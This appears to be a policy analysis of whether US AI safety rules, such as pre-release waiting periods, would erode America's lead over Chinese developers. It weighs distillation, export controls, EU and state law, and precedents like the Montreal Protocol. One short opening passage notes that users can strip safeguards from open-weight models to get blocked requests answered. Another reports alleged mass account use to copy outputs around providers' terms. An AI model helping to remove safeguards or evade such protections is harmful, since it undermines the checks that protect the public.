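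### Models that anyone can run

A law can require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, and it can regulate the cloud companies that rent the model out, but it can't easily control people who have already downloaded the model to their own computers. If the safeguards on a closed model block a request, the user can remove the safeguards from an open model and use that instead.

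Epoch AI found in 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months since January. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open-weight model may have it about four months later. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so any one ability could spread faster or slower. Safeguards on closed models therefore give only temporary protection, though this can allow time, for example, to repair software before attackers get similar tools.

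An American rule on publishing weights would not cover many of the best open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, because their developers are Chinese.

### Selling into a market and training abroad

A rule on what can be sold in a market applies to firms based elsewhere as well as local ones. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confine pigs too tightly, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it.

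A country's rule on training usually applies only within its borders. American inspectors could check whether a data centre in Texas was observing a waiting period, but they have no right to enter one in Hangzhou.

Suppose Congress requires six weeks of testing before any developer sells a model to Americans. OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would both have to wait in the United States but could sell immediately in Brazil. If Congress instead made American companies hold back their models everywhere, DeepSeek would get a six-week head start in Brazil. A limit on training would give DeepSeek a larger advantage, because it could catch up technically and then offer a better model in every market, including the United States.

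Lawmakers can write rules on selling a product that also cover how it is made. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign drug factories and can refuse imports from those that fail. Congress could likewise bar developers from offering a model to American customers unless evaluators had examined how they trained it. But this would put little pressure on a developer that earns almost nothing in the United States or gives its model weights away.

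### How far ahead American developers are

In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is his estimate of the lead's usual upper limit, not its average, and he does not explain in the quoted passage how he arrived at it.

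Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It compares models by their scores on its index and dates them by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that average, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

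Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. That figure is a difference in performance scores, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

Estimates of the lag depend on the method, even when they use the same index. On Epoch AI's index, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is worth about seven months of progress, not four. Such figures can differ partly because models arrive in jumps. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that dating the lag from the leading model just above the follower's score underestimates it, while using the model just below overestimates it. A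 smooth trend line avoids both errors.

### What repeated waits would cost

If Chinese developers did not slow down, a 60-day waiting period would use up 16% of a 12-month lead, and a 90-day period would use up 49% of a six-month lead. With Epoch AI's average lead of seven months, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up 28% to 42%.

These percentages hold only if a developer makes no progress during the wait, but it can keep working with human researchers and older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models what would happen if the United States applied the wait to every improvement from January 2027. In his median estimate, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He calls both figures highly uncertain. If they are right and China does not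 slow down, the waits would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead by the first milestone and 50% to 71% by the second.

A simple formula shows how the waits add up. Let w be the length of each wait in days and d the share of it that really delays the developer. Let c be the share of that delay that also slows Chinese developers, because they learn from American models. Each wait then shortens the lead by

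w × d × (1 − c) days.

The table shows how many waits it would take to use up a lead of seven months, or 213 days.

| Assumption | Waits of 60 days | Waits of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The whole wait is lost and China does not slow down (d = 1, c = 0) | 4 | 3 |
| Half the wait is lost and China does not slow down (d = 0.5, c = 0) | 8 | 5 |
| Half the wait is lost and half the delay also slows China (d = 0.5, c = 0.5) | 15 | 10 |

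If a new frontier model came out every six months, the lead would last less than two years under the first assumption and at least five years under the third. The formula leaves out the American advantage in computing power, which could rebuild some of the lead between waits.

### Copied outputs

Much therefore depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American ones. One way they do so is through distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in Senate testimony as prompting one model for outputs that can help to train another. She described a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such interactions. Distillation also saves the Chinese developer computing power, because the American company's chips produce the data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer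 has improved its models this way, others can freely distil from them.

The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain somewhat more than this overall, since they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy methods that others have proven. As an example of how fast ideas spread, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a leading model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

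ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow them at all. In that case, a 60-to-90-day wait would use up only 15% to 22% of the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead, and that holding back releases would be the least damaging way to do so. If American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

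The effect of Amodei's waiting period is less certain, because it restricts using a model for research but not selling it. A Chinese company could buy access through a reseller and start learning from the model immediately, while the American company that built it had to wait 60 days to use it in research. The rule would preserve more of the lead if developers also delayed the release or made copying much harder.

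According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data lost to copying by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. The code a model writes and the actions it takes often remain visible, and a Chinese developer can check copied code by running it. Such copying helps most with programming, the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

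American companies supplied most of the evidence about copying, and they compete with the firms they accuse. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique in the industry and objects to treating it as theft or a threat to national security. Both sides could be partly right, since a common technique can still break a supplier's terms of service. Either way, a rival can get close to the leader by copying but can't overtake it by copying alone.

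### Export controls

Access to chips affects the lead more directly. Kyle Chan told a House committee that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, short of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and argues that safety rules cost too little to change who wins.

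IFP's estimate also implies that the United States could give up a lot of computing power and lose a modest amount of time. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American developers that used only half their chips would lose about three months of their lead.

Amodei wants Congress to combine domestic safety rules with tighter export controls, which he thinks would let American companies develop AI more carefully. According to Infocom, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. He asked Congress to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

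Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Chinese companies can get around them by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, and a chip shortage gives China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects this to take about ten years. That is long enough for the controls to protect a lead during the next few waiting periods, but they would become a weaker basis for permanent rules.

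### Positions in Washington and Beijing

Trump and Sacks both use competition with China as an argument against strict rules. Their concern is reasonable if a small lead decides who controls a very powerful technology. But the administration has not always put protecting that lead first. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. If a few months' lead is too important to give up for safety tests, it is hard to see why the government should give up part of it for revenue.

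Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that this weakens the objection. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead would allow if the United States slowed down alone. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown.

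They disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. If a few extra months are enough, American rules could work without China. If researchers need five years, even a 14-month lead is too short.

OpenAI has called for compatible international standards, which would spare developers from repeating similar tests in every country and put them on equal terms wherever governments adopted the standards. The standards would not affect developers whose governments refused to adopt them or never enforced them.

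Amodei's proposals on chips help explain the Global Times' complaint that he wanted to hold China back. He asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials may reasonably wonder why they should accept limits on AI development from a country that is also trying to stop them from buying chips.

China already has its own binding AI rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on content and training data. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, the service can't launch until both are done. But officials use this process largely to control political content, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. A government standards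 body published a framework in September 2025 that covers loss of control of AI, but it is voluntary. Regulation therefore burdens Chinese developers, but it is not aimed mainly at the dangers that Amodei wants to address.

The United States and China began to cooperate a little in September 2026. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his essay of 30 November, but on 1 December Lifland was still urging the United States to negotiate a slowdown.

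An incident channel could help if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel does not limit what developers may build. A joint limit would require each government to check the other's data centres, and Amodei acknowledged in September that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge.

### How other regimes reached outsiders

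Governments have extended rules to foreign competitors before, usually by controlling something the outsiders needed.

#### Trade limits under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and barred members from trading in them with countries that stayed out. Later, it also barred members from importing products from those countries that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country could not profit by staying out and selling to members. Richer members paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

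Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, because a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate their supply chain. In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He hoped other countries would join by meeting its standards, but the coalition would also reject AI-powered repression, a condition China's government is unlikely to accept. The Montreal Protocol rewarded any country that adopted its limits. Current export controls can slow China, but they give it no reason to adopt safety rules because they apply whether or not it does.

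Cheating on the protocol was also easier to detect than cheating on AI rules would be, because banned chemicals can be measured in the air, while training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

#### Checks on foreign aviation authorities

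Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether the government of each foreign airline that flies to the United States supervises safety to international standards, instead of inspecting every airline itself. If a government fails, its airlines can't add routes to the United States or sell seats on their flights through American partners. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico strengthened its aviation agency.

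The United States could similarly accept models that a competent foreign AI regulator had approved. This might work well for Britain or Japan, whose developers want American customers. It would put less pressure on China, and it would first require an international standard for supervising AI.

#### Port inspections

Shipowners can register a ship in a country with lax supervision, but the ship still has to enter ports elsewhere. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, even if the country of registration never signed the relevant treaty. They also inspect ships from countries with poor records more often, so registering in a lax country can lead to delays. Owners can still avoid the stricter inspections by sending their worst ships to regions with weaker ones.

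A law could require cloud companies to host only AI models that had passed an inspection, including foreign models. This would cover most large businesses, which rent computing power, but not someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

#### The Basel capital accord

The Basel accord of 1988 is the closest precedent for using common rules to relieve competitive pressure. A bank with more capital can survive larger losses, but capital is expensive, and American banks complained that stricter rules would help their Japanese rivals. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, which gave other governments a reason to join. The accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

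The shared capital requirement did not burden all banks equally. Japanese banks could count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, so a rising stock market made the requirement much easier for them to meet. When share prices fell after 1989, their capital fell too. Like the banks, AI developers want access to American and European customers and investors, but without an agreed measure of risk, two governments could require the same safety test and run it very differently.

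### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries. Companies want to sell in the large EU market, and it is often cheaper to make one product that meets EU standards than to make a separate version for other markets. Other governments may later copy the rules.

General-purpose AI models fit part of this theory. A developer usually trains a model once at great cost, so if EU rules lead it to remove a dangerous ability, customers elsewhere probably get the same safer model. The EU's first list of signatories to its voluntary code for these models, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no major Chinese developer.

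Rules on release dates are much less likely to spread, because a company can launch later in Europe. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not offer in the EU its next models that handled both images and text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. If the EU required a six-week test before release, developers could sell everywhere else during those weeks, and they would still compete on speed in the American market.

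There is some evidence that governments copy the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in putting special duties on high-impact systems. But the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems that year, which gives other governments a reason to wait. EU law may therefore improve how developers document and test models around the world, but it can't set the pace of development in California or Hangzhou.

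### State and federal law in the United States

Differing state rules on sales burden every large developer alike, but a developer could avoid a state limit on training. It could move its research out of California, for example, and keep selling there, much as it could move abroad to avoid a federal limit.

Federal pre-emption of state laws would put developers on more equal terms, but at a lower standard if the federal rule was weaker than the state laws it replaced. A 2025 proposal, which Amodei opposed, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by order.

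Amodei now wants a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. This would protect against a weak national rule and only slightly reduce uniformity among the leading developers. thezvi would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but on frontier safety he would accept this only for what the federal law already covers.

According to ot.gr (2026), Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for stricter rules. But most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and Trump can veto any that pass until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Some progressives want far more than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

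A compromise might combine some safety duties with the pre-emption that many companies want. Export controls may be easier to pass, because they have support in both parties and Congress could attach them to the defence bill. If Congress passed only the controls, American developers might gain time against China but would still have the same reasons to race one another.
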